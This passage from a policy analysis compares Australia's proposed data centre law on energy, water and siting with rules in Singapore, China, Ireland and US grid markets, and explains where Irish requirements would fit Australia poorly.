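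Singapore's government controls land, water and new data centre capacity, so in practice it can already consider all three together, though through several agencies and rules rather than one law. As a city-state, it also doesn't have the division of powers between national and state governments that makes Australia's plan difficult.

China's national policies on data centre location and energy may come closest to Australia's plan. Since 2022, the Chinese government has steered large data centres towards a network of national computing hubs. It later set a goal for new data centres in those hubs to get more than 80 per cent of their power from renewable sources. But these policies rely heavily on planning targets, while Albanese has promised legal obligations.

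Australia could therefore plausibly claim to be first if it passes one law with binding duties on energy, water and siting. It has not done so yet, and Clayton Utz noted that much of the detail was still unsettled after National Cabinet's August meeting. The claim would be weak if the law set firm energy duties but only required owners to minimise water use and left every siting decision to the states.

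South Australia published plans for its own data centre and AI legislation in June, a month before Albanese's speech. According to Pinsent Masons, the plans included a dedicated planning process and requirements for sustainable energy and water use.

### Where the comparisons fail

Ireland's yearly matching rule would be weaker in Australia because the two countries have different cheap sources of renewable power. An Irish developer will usually rely heavily on wind, which produces at night and generates more in winter. In Australia, an owner could comply with solar alone. Ireland's 80 per cent requirement would therefore lose some of its effect in Australia without the AEMC's peak and off-peak periods.

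Ireland's requirement for a nearby power plant also suits Ireland better than it would suit Australia. Ireland has so many data centres around one city on a small grid that a plant elsewhere may not help. The NEM covers a much larger area, and a battery or pumped hydro plant hundreds of kilometres away can support Sydney if the transmission lines have room. Requiring a plant beside every Australian data centre would often be wasteful, though it would make more sense on Darwin's small, isolated grid.

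Ireland and PJM pay generators for capacity, so their regulators can build data centre duties into those payments. The NEM, like ERCOT, mostly pays for energy and relies on high prices and contracts to attract new plants. That supports the AEMC's decision to start with firm contracts, even though a physical plant is easier to check.

Water rules are the hardest to compare between countries because climates differ. Dublin's average July afternoon is around 20°C, so a data centre there can cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate little water. Western Sydney's average January afternoon is close to 30°C. Omitting a water limit is therefore much less risky for Ireland than for Australia, and a PUE that is easy to reach in Germany could require far more evaporation in Queensland.
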